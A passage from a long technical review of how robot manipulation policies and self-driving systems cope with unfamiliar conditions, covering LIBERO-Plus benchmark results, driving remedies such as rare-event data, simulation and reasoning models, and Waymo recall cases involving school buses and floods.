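| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 76.5% | 97.1% |
| Camera position or angle | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background textures | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Noise in the images | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All 10,030 variants | 15.6% | 69.6% |

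OpenVLA's success rate fell by about four-fifths and OpenVLA-OFT's by more than a quarter. Some of the changes are large, though Fei and colleagues call them "modest". The camera can move up to twice as far away, or swing round the scene by up to 75 degrees. The overall percentages also depend on how many variants of each kind the test contains.

OpenVLA-OFT's actions depended little on its instructions, so its 79.5% score on reworded instructions is weak evidence that it understands language. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, its score hardly changed on the object-handling tasks and fell sharply only on the longer tasks. When they changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it usually still went for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. This is an example of shortcut learning, because the scene in standard LIBERO often reveals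 the task and a policy can succeed without using the instruction.

Part of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage over OpenVLA came from a second camera on the arm's wrist. OpenVLA uses only one fixed camera. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's score under camera changes fell from 56.4% to 10.4%. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view changes little when someone moves the other camera or dims the lights. It didn't help when the arm started in a new pose, and the version without it did slightly better on that test.

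### Two changes at once

A real kitchen can differ from the training scenes in its lighting, layout and background all at once. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each pair. They measured whether two changes together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. If the effects are independent,

success with both = (success with A × success with B) / success with neither

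Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in the usual scene and 60% of the time after either change alone. Each change then removes a third of its successes, so the expected success rate with both is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 40%. The measured success rates were consistently lower than the expected rates calculated this way. Tests that change one thing at a time may therefore overestimate how well a policy would do in an unfamiliar room, even if they cover every kind of difference between that room and the usual scene.

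### Faults inside the robot

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes the scene and the images of it. A robot can also misjudge the position of its own gripper or receive its commands late. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added faults of this kind and tested 22 disturbances in all, each at three strengths. It compared every disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same task from the same starting state. The tests comprised 93,800 runs by seven policies, none of which had extra training for the disturbances.

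The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without disturbances and 40% to 63% of runs with them. π0.5 did best in both conditions, falling from 97% to 62.7%. Two policies that both scored 95% without disturbances differed by almost eight percentage points when disturbances were added.

The next table shows what share of their normal success rate the policies kept under some of the disturbances. For example, a policy whose success rate falls from 90% to 45% has kept half.

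| Disturbance | Average success kept | Worst policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks part of the camera's view | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong readings of the gripper's position | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Delayed commands | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Distracting text in the instruction | 49% | 0.4% | 72% |

Blocked views and delayed commands hurt every policy. Motion blur and distracting text did similar harm on average, but they ruined some policies and affected others much less, so a developer can't tell from the average whether a particular robot has the problem. OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely with even the mildest distracting text, so a test with only strong disturbances would have missed how easily it fails. Extra objects on the table did comparatively little damage, and the policies kept 78% of their success rate on average.

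Scores on undisturbed tests also vary between studies. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on standard LIBERO in Fei and colleagues' study and 92.5% in this one, which used different settings and a tenth as many runs. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from how the tests were run rather than from the robots.

### Scores in 2026

Several models from 2026 have reported overall scores of about 80% to 88% on LIBERO-Plus. An important difference between them is whether their developers trained them on the more than 20,000 demonstrations, recorded in altered scenes, that come with LIBERO-Plus.

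| Model | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Trained on altered scenes | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | No | Starting pose 60.8%, camera 65.7% |
| Libra-VLA | 97.2% | 79.5% | No | Starting pose 48.8%, camera 68.9% |
| Libra-VLA, after training on altered scenes | Not given | 82.3% | Yes | Starting pose 41.8%, layout 75.3% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | Unclear | Layout 58.4%, camera 60.9% |

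The ABot-M0 figures come from *RoboSeed*, for which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained another team's model with a different language model inside. The model's developers are credited with a similar score, 80.5%. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested their own model in *Libra-VLA*.

The highest figure in the table is uncertain. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move, and reports an 87.8% success rate across all variants. But weighting its seven separate scores by the number of variants of each kind, as counted in *RoboSeed*, gives about 82.8%. The same calculation gives the published totals for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the weights are probably right. *ΔWAM* also refers to training on "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's original ones or the altered ones.

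Results for π0.5 show why ranking models across papers would be misleading. Wei and colleagues trained it on the altered scenes and measured 75.7%, while *ΔWAM* lists it at 85.7%. For new starting poses, the figures are 41.7% and 77.5%, a gap larger than most of the differences between models.

Comparing policies within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, trained several policies and tested them all on the same 1,506 altered tasks, 15% of LIBERO-Plus. One policy scored 98.2% on standard LIBERO and 64.5% on the altered tasks, while another scored 96.8% and 80%. A developer choosing between these two by their standard LIBERO scores would have picked the much less robust one.

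### Household bodies and real rooms

A household robot may have two arms, a waist and hands with fingers, which makes even familiar tasks harder. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 to control a simulated humanoid upper body with 29 joints, using 1,000 demonstrations for each of 24 tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 574 of 1,200 attempts (47.8%), even though it had trained on these tasks. In some failures the hand swept the object away or closed before reaching it. In one run the hand stayed 20 to 30 cm from its target while the joints closely followed the policy's commands, which suggests that the commands themselves were wrong. The same design scored near 97% on LIBERO, but that score doesn't show how well it will control a more complicated body.

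*ΔWAM* also includes trials on two kinds of real robot, one with a simple gripper and one with dexterous hands. The developers trained the policies separately on each of five tasks, then changed the layout, the tabletop background or the colour of the light. They scored each attempt by how much of the task the robot completed, with 1 for the whole task.

| Task | ΔWAM, usual conditions | ΔWAM, changed conditions | π0.5, usual conditions | π0.5, changed conditions |
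|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Insert test tubes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Move ingredients | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Wipe a board | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Cook a meal | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Each figure for changed conditions is an average over three conditions. Some scores fell sharply, with ΔWAM losing more than half of its score for wiping a board and π0.5 losing two-thirds of its score for moving ingredients. As in the simulations, a new background or a coloured lamp can disrupt a task the robot has learned.

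The exact numbers are much less reliable, because each one for usual conditions comes from three attempts. A robot that succeeds half the time will succeed in all three attempts, or fail in all three, in a quarter of such tests. The people who ran the trials had also developed one of the competing policies. In a blind evaluation, the people who set out the objects and score the attempts can't favour a policy, even by accident, because they don't know which one is running. In a distributed evaluation, several laboratories test the same policies on their own robots, which shows whether a result depends on a particular room or robot.

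These trials are also weak evidence of how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar home. Each robot had trained on its tasks beforehand, and the testers chose which changes it would face. Wei and colleagues made one of their real tasks less predictable by placing a sponge and a stain at random on a table, but they worked in a controlled laboratory under close supervision. In an unfamiliar home, the furniture, lighting, objects and floor space would all differ at once. A fair test would use homes that supplied none of the training data and count every attempt, including those in which a person had to step in.

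### Whether better scores mean general robustness

The strongest evidence for broad improvement is that scores have risen without training on the altered scenes. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus in 2025. ABot-M0 and Libra-VLA reached about 80% in 2026 after training only on the standard demonstrations, so they can't have memorised the right motion for each altered scene.

Liu and colleagues trained a planner on new positions and new tasks, but not on changes of camera, lighting or starting pose, and ran LIBERO-Plus only after finalizing their training settings. The planner's LIBERO-Plus score rose from 19.2% to 72.2%, with gains of 48 to 56 points for every kind of change. The similar gains suggest that it mainly learned to operate the robot, which it had done badly under all conditions. But it scored 75.2% on new starting poses, far above OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9%. This may be partly because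 the planner can look at a failed attempt and try again.

Training directly on the altered scenes produced less encouraging results. Fei and colleagues did this with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned all 40 tasks at once, and Wei and colleagues with Libra-VLA.

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after | Libra-VLA before | Libra-VLA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 94.5% |
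| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 48.8% | 41.8% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% | 95.3% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 75.3% |
| Overall | 67.9% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 82.3% |

Both models became much better at handling a moved camera. OpenVLA-OFT improved only slightly on new starting poses, and Libra-VLA got worse on four of the seven kinds of change even though its overall score rose. If the training had produced a general ability to cope with differences, the gains should have been more even. Some of the small drops could be due to chance variation between training runs, but a drop of almost ten points on reworded instructions is hard to explain that way.

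New starting poses may be difficult for the reason Ross and Bagnell gave, since an arm that starts in an unfamiliar pose is off the demonstrator's path from the first moment. They are not impossible for learned policies, however, and ΔWAM reports 96.2% on them.

Skills may not carry over to another benchmark either. *ΔWAM* reports a second version of the policy, trained for a two-armed robot and tested on the same seven kinds of change in RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. It scored 91.3% with new layouts and 19.1% with a moved camera, compared with 58.4% and 60.9% on LIBERO-Plus. The policy's main weakness differed between the two benchmarks, although the tasks and robots also differ, so the two sets of scores don't measure exactly the same thing.

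Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it. ΔWAM compared three settings of its method on LIBERO-Plus and kept the one that scored best. This is a common way to improve a model, but the final score then partly reflects choosing a setting that suits the test. Fail2Drive bans training on its new scenarios, which helps, but a team could still use scores on those scenarios to choose among designs. A test would give stronger evidence if its organisers kept the changes secret until the model was final.

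The results support a limited improvement. Newer policies cope better with several kinds of change, including some they never trained on. But a high overall score is a poor predictor of how a policy will handle any one kind of change, and is even less reliable for kinds that weren't tested. For example, none of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus alters the object the arm has to pick up. Pans and spoons in real kitchens vary in weight and length, and even a slightly longer drill bit caused trouble for the robot that won the DARPA finals.

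## Trials of remedies: more data, generated rare events and models that reason

Developers are trying three main ways to make driving systems better at handling unusual situations. They search fleet recordings for rare events to train on, generate such events in simulation, and build models that describe a scene in words before choosing a path. All three have raised scores in published trials, but most of these trials were open-loop or used the same kinds of event for training and testing. It is much less clear whether the gains extend to kinds of event a model never trained on.

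### Searching fleet recordings

A fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so an operator needs a way to find the unusual parts. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut recordings from Motional, a US self-driving company, into 30-second clips. They ran more than 100,000 clips through Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that takes in images and text. For each clip, Gemini described the scene and the car's behaviour, then gave a score from 1 to 10.

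An unusual element counts only if it changes what the vehicle does. A clip of a deer standing beside the road should score no more than 4 if the car drives on as usual, but at least 5 if the car brakes for the deer. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted about 82% of them. The final collection has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, from several US cities.

This rule removes unusual scenes that need no response, but it can also remove some of the worst failures. If a car passed a stopped school bus without slowing down, its behaviour wouldn't have changed, so the rule would tend to give the clip a low score. An operator would have to find such cases another way, such as through complaints or by checking recordings against traffic law.

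Most of the selected events are only moderately unusual. About 81% scored 5 or 6, and 0.4%, or roughly 80 clips, scored 9 or 10. Roadworks account for 42.8% of the training clips.

### What the selected clips add

Huang and colleagues tested their own driving model, nuVLA, on 1,000 clips that they had kept out of training. The model proposes a path for the next five seconds, and the score is

planning score = collision score × road score × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness)

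Scores run from 0 to 100. A path gets zero if it leaves the road or causes a collision with another road user. Likeness to the recorded drive depends on how close the path ends to the car's recorded position after five seconds, with full marks within 1 metre and none beyond 8 metres.

nuVLA scored 65.0 after training on the selected clips and 52.6 after training on NAVSIM, a collection of more ordinary driving. Training on rare events therefore seems to help with rare events, although the two collections also differ in their sensors. In the opposite direction, a version trained on the rare clips scored 72.7 on NAVSIM's own test, while the version trained on NAVSIM scored 82.0. An operator who replaced ordinary driving with rare events, instead of adding to it, might make the car worse at everyday driving.

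Another experiment gives weak evidence on whether practice with one kind of event helps with others. Huang and colleagues removed roadworks clips at random until these made up only 20% of the training data, which meant discarding more than a quarter of all clips. nuVLA's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. They also retrained a separate model that answers questions about driving scenes. On scenes without roadworks, its accuracy at locating objects fell from 46% to 33%, but its accuracy on driving decisions and traffic rules hardly changed (77.0% before, 77.1% after). The model had apparently learned from the roadworks clips how to locate things in any scene, but not what to do in other kinds of situation. This is one trial with one model, and the losses could be due to the smaller amount of data rather than the change in mix.

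The main objection to searching a fleet's recordings is that they contain only events the fleet has already met, on the roads where it drives. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, reply that much more varied data already exists. They found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced new collections of real driving data, from nearly 50 countries. Most researchers still use three collections from a handful of cities, partly because the others are hard to find, use incompatible formats or have gone offline. Combining all the collections would add many new kinds of event, but most kinds would still be missing if the tail is as heavy as in Koopman's worse case.

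### Generating rare events

A simulator can create dangerous situations that ordinary driving lacks, but the developer has to decide which ones to create. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) choose them based on the weaknesses of the model they want to improve.

SPHINX first runs the driving model in a simulator and looks for signs of trouble in each frame. It checks which parts of the image influenced the model's output, how much the steering and braking vary when the model processes the same frame several times with small random changes, and how abruptly the commands change between frames. A vision-language model examines the suspicious stretches and writes a diagnosis, such as braking too late for an oncoming car. A language model then designs new scenarios that pose the same problem. SPHINX discards or repairs any that won't run or that break the laws of physics or traffic rules,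 then retrains the driving model on the rest together with its original data.

Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with two earlier generators, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker. The test covered five kinds of danger: a car cutting in, a sudden stop ahead, a parked car pulling out, a collision course at an intersection and a wrong-way driver. The table shows the percentage of test scenarios that each driving model completed without an offence, averaged over the five kinds of danger.

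| Driving model | Before retraining | After ChatScene | After LLM-Attacker | After SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

These are very large gains, but they don't show that the models can handle new kinds of danger. The test scenarios came from the three generators, including SPHINX, and Do and colleagues report no results for any kind of danger absent from the generated training data. They interpret the high scores across all five kinds as a sign of strong generalization. But they criticise earlier methods because retraining may improve a model only "on a narrow set of generated cases", and the same objection applies to their own results.

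SPHINX tries to correct a general fault rather than teach a response to one scene. Before retraining, one model kept accelerating towards a wrong-way car and braked fully only in the last frame in the paper. After retraining, it released the accelerator and braked steadily at about 40% of full force. A model that has learned to brake early for anything approaching might do the same for a runaway trailer. Do and colleagues could check this by leaving wrong-way drivers out of the generated training data and then testing the model on them.

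The filter also limits which surprises SPHINX can produce. It requires signs, signals and road layout to agree, so that any failure can be attributed to the driving model. Real roadworks often break that requirement, for example when cones lead traffic across a painted line.

### Waymo's world model

A hand-built simulator contains only the objects and behaviour that programmers put into it. A world model is a neural network that has learned from recordings to generate what a camera or other sensor would show next, given what the vehicle does. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one that Waymo built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes, and adapted to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. A simulation can begin with a real event and continue with generated images. Waymo's examples include simulations of a tornado and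 an encounter with an elephant.

Waymo uses Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and the behaviour of other traffic, or describe the weather and scene in words. Genie 3 gained its general knowledge from training on a very large and varied set of videos. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo said this knowledge lets it explore situations its fleet has never directly observed. At the time, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver on real roads and billions of miles in simulation. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the company was using the model to train its driving software on rare cases.

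If training on generated events works, it partly answers the objection that a fleet can learn only from situations it has encountered. However, a generated elephant may look convincing but move unlike a real one or reflect lidar pulses incorrectly, and the car would then learn the wrong response. Engineers also have to think of an event before they can generate it.

The trade site Martechvibe pointed out that Waymo's announcement gave no benchmark comparisons or independent validation, so outsiders can't tell how much the simulated events improved the cars. The closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 happened after Waymo introduced the model, but they don't show that simulated training fails, because Waymo may have done little of it for closed lanes.

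### From a written explanation to a path

Nvidia's Alpamayo models generate a short explanation of the driving decision before they produce a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on an early version, calls this explanation a chain of causation. For example, a model might generate "slow down because a worker is stepping out from behind a van."

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the model works. A vision-language model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes the explanation one piece at a time. A second network, the action expert, then receives the vision-language model's internal calculations for the images and the text. It uses these to turn random numbers into accelerations and curvatures, which other software converts into a path.

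The action expert learns by mixing random noise with what a real driver did. For a mixing level t between 0 and 1,

mixed value = (1 − t) × noise + t × real value

direction to learn = real value − noise

Suppose the driver's acceleration was −2 and the noise is 1. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, the mixed value is −0.5, and the correct direction is −3. The network learns to predict that direction from the mixed value and the scene. On the road it has no driver's acceleration to work from, so it starts with pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in small steps.

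This design lets the explanation influence the path but doesn't force the two to agree. For example, the explanation could mention a worker while the path keeps the car at full speed. To make the model's explanations match its driving, Nvidia added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and learns from a score.

### Alpamayo on other people's data

*Alpamayo-R1* reports results mainly on Nvidia's internal data, along with LingoQA, a public set of questions about driving scenes. Other researchers have since tested a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, on data they chose.

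Huang and colleagues ran it on their rare-event clips without any extra training. It scored 50.5, lower than every model they had trained on those clips. Its collision score of 90.3, however, was about the same as those of UniAD and DiffusionDrive, two models without language that had been trained on the clips. It fell furthest behind them on likeness, scoring 33.8 against their 48.8 and 52.0. Some of its paths may therefore have differed from the recorded driver's without being dangerous.

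Yoo and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings from India and from bad weather in Northern Europe. It misread traffic lights, misunderstood scenes, gave priority to the wrong road users and had difficulty with unpredictable traffic. They call these failures systematic, but they report no failure rate and present only selected examples, which don't show why the model failed. Nvidia has released driving data from 25 countries in Europe and North America, so fog and snow may have caused more of the trouble in Northern Europe than unfamiliar roads did. India differs from that data in its vehicles, roads and driving customs, any of which may have contributed to the failures there.

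### Reasoning in training or on the road

A fairer test of the value of reasoning changes only that part of a model. Huang and colleagues trained nuVLA on the same clips with and without written labels. Spatial labels give the positions, distances and movements of nearby objects. Decision labels explain what the car did, and counterfactual labels describe what could have gone wrong if it had done something else. They averaged the planning scores over three training runs.

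| Labels added to training | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.5 |
| Spatial | 70.2 |
| Decision | 71.5 |
| Decision and counterfactual | 72.3 |
| All three | 72.9 |

The labels helped even though the model wrote nothing while driving. Huang and colleagues also trained a version with decision labels that wrote an explanation and then used it to plan. It scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds per decision, while the version that planned directly scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies the reasoning stage as the main source of delay in Nvidia's model.

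The decision labels may also be biased by hindsight. Gemini drafted them after seeing where the car went, and was instructed to interpret the scene in a way that justified that path, so it would have tried to justify even needless braking. Human experts corrected the drafts and removed cases they couldn't settle, but Huang and colleagues accept that some bias may remain. This bias can't fully explain the gain, because the planning score compares only the paths, not the text.

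Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on the Bench2Drive routes in a closed-loop test, with its written commentary switched on and off. The commentary improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should write. This switch raised SimLingo's success rate to 76% and made the model about two and a half times as fast.

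A switch trained on a different driving model raised SimLingo's success only to 72%, so whether reasoning in words helps seems to depend on the model as well as the scene. Even the faster version needed about half a second per decision. The simulator ran at less than a tenth of real speed, so simulated traffic effectively waited for the model, which real traffic would not do.

### Reasoning only when the scene is difficult

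People often drive by habit and think deliberately only when something looks odd. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on this principle. A small network, the arbiter, estimates from the camera image the probability that the scene is complex. If the probability is below 0.7, the planner chooses an action directly. Otherwise, it first fills in a fixed form covering the conditions, critical objects, available lanes and intended action.

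A rule-based program checks whether the form and the action agree. For instance, if the form lists an obstacle in the car's path, the action must be to slow down or stop. During training, the planner earned rewards for passing these checks and for choosing the right action. The share of complex scenes in which its form and action agreed rose from 62.2% to 97.2%, and its accuracy on all 574 test scenes rose from 70.7% to 80.1%.

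Using the form selectively also worked better than always using it. Accuracy was 73.9% when the planner never used the form and 77.9% when it always did. In one easy scene, the full form led the planner to identify a risk that didn't exist and make an unnecessary cautious manoeuvre.

Yang and colleagues then tested the planner on six outside sets of difficult scenes, with about 100 scenes in each.

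| Outside set | Complex scenes the arbiter missed | Correct action | Form and action consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night driving | 19.8% | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| Rain or snow with poor visibility | 33.8% | 59.7% | 80.9% |
| Construction zones | 16.7% | 66.8% | 89.1% |
| Complex intersections | 20.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Dense urban traffic | 21.2% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| Traffic-sign reasoning | 38.6% | 56.9% | 78.8% |
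| Average | 25.1% | 65.5% | 85.2% |

With about 100 scenes per set, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, so the ranking of the sets is uncertain. The overall fall from 80.1% to 65.5% is too large to be chance. The outside sets have no matched familiar versions, so some of the fall may be due to harder scenes rather than unfamiliar ones.

The arbiter missed 6.7% of complex scenes in the original test and 25.1% in the outside sets. This is a serious weakness of selective reasoning, because the planner may skip its careful check in scenes that need one. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduced the share of complex scenes missed in the original test to 3.4% and raised the average delay from 430 to 471 milliseconds.

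The planner can also be consistent and wrong. If it overlooks a pedestrian, leaves the pedestrian off the form and drives on, its form and action still agree. Yang and colleagues give no outside scores for the planner without the form, so their results don't show whether reasoning helped in unfamiliar scenes. The planner also chooses only broad actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and has not yet driven in a closed-loop test.

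### Reasoning or scale

Yu and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for driving systems is shifting from perception to reasoning, though they don't claim that perception is solved. They think weak reasoning makes perception errors and conflicts between rules more harmful. On this view, a car could train on another million clips and still fail to interpret an unfamiliar gesture by a police officer.

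Others expect that a model trained on enough varied driving will learn the right behaviour without reasoning in words. Yoo and colleagues hold a similar view, since they attribute much of the problem to the narrow range of data researchers use. However, they ask for more variety and don't claim that more data alone would be enough.

The nuReasoning results offer support for both more data and models that reason. Adding written labels to the same clips raised the planning score by more than eight points, and removing roadworks clips lowered it by five. But the labels are also data. Spatial labels alone, which mostly record where things are and how they move, produced over two-thirds of the full gain, so much of the improvement may come from richer descriptions of each scene rather than from reasoning.

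General knowledge from pretraining also didn't directly give models driving skill. Without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 55% of the multiple-choice questions on driving decisions and traffic rules, and located fewer than 3% of objects accurately enough. After training on the nuReasoning labels, Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, answered 70% of the questions correctly and located 46% of objects accurately enough, but none of its five-second forecasts of how other road users would move came within an average of 1 metre of their actual paths.

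### What a decisive test would compare

Researchers could settle much of this by training four versions of one driving model. The first would learn only from ordinary driving. The second would also get rare events, the third would instead get reasoning labels and write explanations, and the fourth would combine the two. They would spend the same amount on extra clips as on reasoning labels, and each version would use the same computing power. A fifth version, trained on the labels but not writing explanations, would separate the benefit of richer training from that of reasoning on the road.

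Outside organisers would exclude whole kinds of event, such as traffic breaks or people directing traffic, from all the training data and keep their choice secret from the developers. They would then test every version in a closed loop, on pairs of routes like those Gerstenecker and colleagues used, with traffic that kept moving while the model computed. Reliably distinguishing a 55% success rate from a 65% one would take roughly 370 separate routes per version, several times the number of altered routes in Fail2Drive.

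The organisers should also repeat the test, adding more kinds of event to the training data each time. If more data is enough, the models should fail less and less often on the excluded kinds, and reasoning should help less. If reasoning is essential, the versions that reason should keep a clear lead on the excluded kinds, however many others are in the training data.

Testers could check whether a model's explanation affects its driving by changing the cause of a decision and seeing whether both the explanation and the path change. If roadworks moved to another lane and the explanation changed but the car still swerved, the explanation would not be guiding the car. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) takes this approach with models including Alpamayo 1.5. It distinguishes objects that affect the driving decision from those that are only visible, and measures errors in the path for both original and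 altered scenes.

It is difficult to test models only on situations that are entirely new to them, because the text and video used in pretraining may already include traffic breaks. The organisers could reduce this problem by inventing new combinations of objects, signals and instructions, and asking experienced drivers beforehand whether the right response to each is clear.

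## Case reports: school buses, floods, roadworks and police signals

None of the trials described so far tested a commercial robotaxi. The most detailed public evidence about these cars comes from recall filings, in which a company must describe the defect, the repair and the events that led to the recall. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls covering four kinds of situation.

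| What the cars mishandled | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Software, in every car by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy still in development at filing |
| Freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Software, in every car by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; software unfinished |
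| Officers directing traffic by hand | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Software, in every car by 6 November 2026 |

The number of vehicles in a recall counts every vehicle with the affected system, not the number of failures. The flood filing, for example, describes a single event. Because Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, it sometimes repairs them before it files the recall.

### School buses

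Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street, facing the bus's right side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo replied that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign weren't visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children.

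In October, Waymo's engineers found a more general fault. The software includes a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way. In the filing that NHTSA published, Waymo reports that the behaviour began with that release, although the feature was older.

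The fault arose because a software change affected an existing feature, so adding more recordings of school buses to the training data might not have prevented it. Testing the new release on replays of earlier bus encounters might have revealed the problem.

Waymo decided on 30 October to release a software fix outside its normal schedule. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event that Waymo traced to the fault.

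The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six. In one Austin case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later.

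The recall filing lists only 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the school districts' figures, because the districts counted violations they had documented, while Waymo counted citations it had linked to this particular fault.

The repair didn't end the violations. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) cites a letter, posted by NHTSA, in which Austin's school district told Waymo that five had occurred in November after the company claimed to have updated its software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, since Waymo installed it over 12 days. But the district recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo updated the last car. That week, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers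 in this respect.

A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause, an error by a remote human agent. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had been right to stop, but the November repair did not protect against an agent's error.

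On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says it opened the query because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when the repair was complete.

Most of the violations came after the repair, which means it failed to cover many of the ways in which a car can pass a bus illegally. The repair may still have reduced the weekly number of violations. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair, and almost a year has passed since, so most violations would have come afterwards even if the repair had halved the weekly number.

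Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, later updates may have worked better than the first one. But a citation requires someone to record and pursue the violation, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of all encounters with buses would be.

### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and drove on. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

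Waymo responded the same day by restricting its cars when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA responded to the filing by saying that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and would have to submit an amended report.

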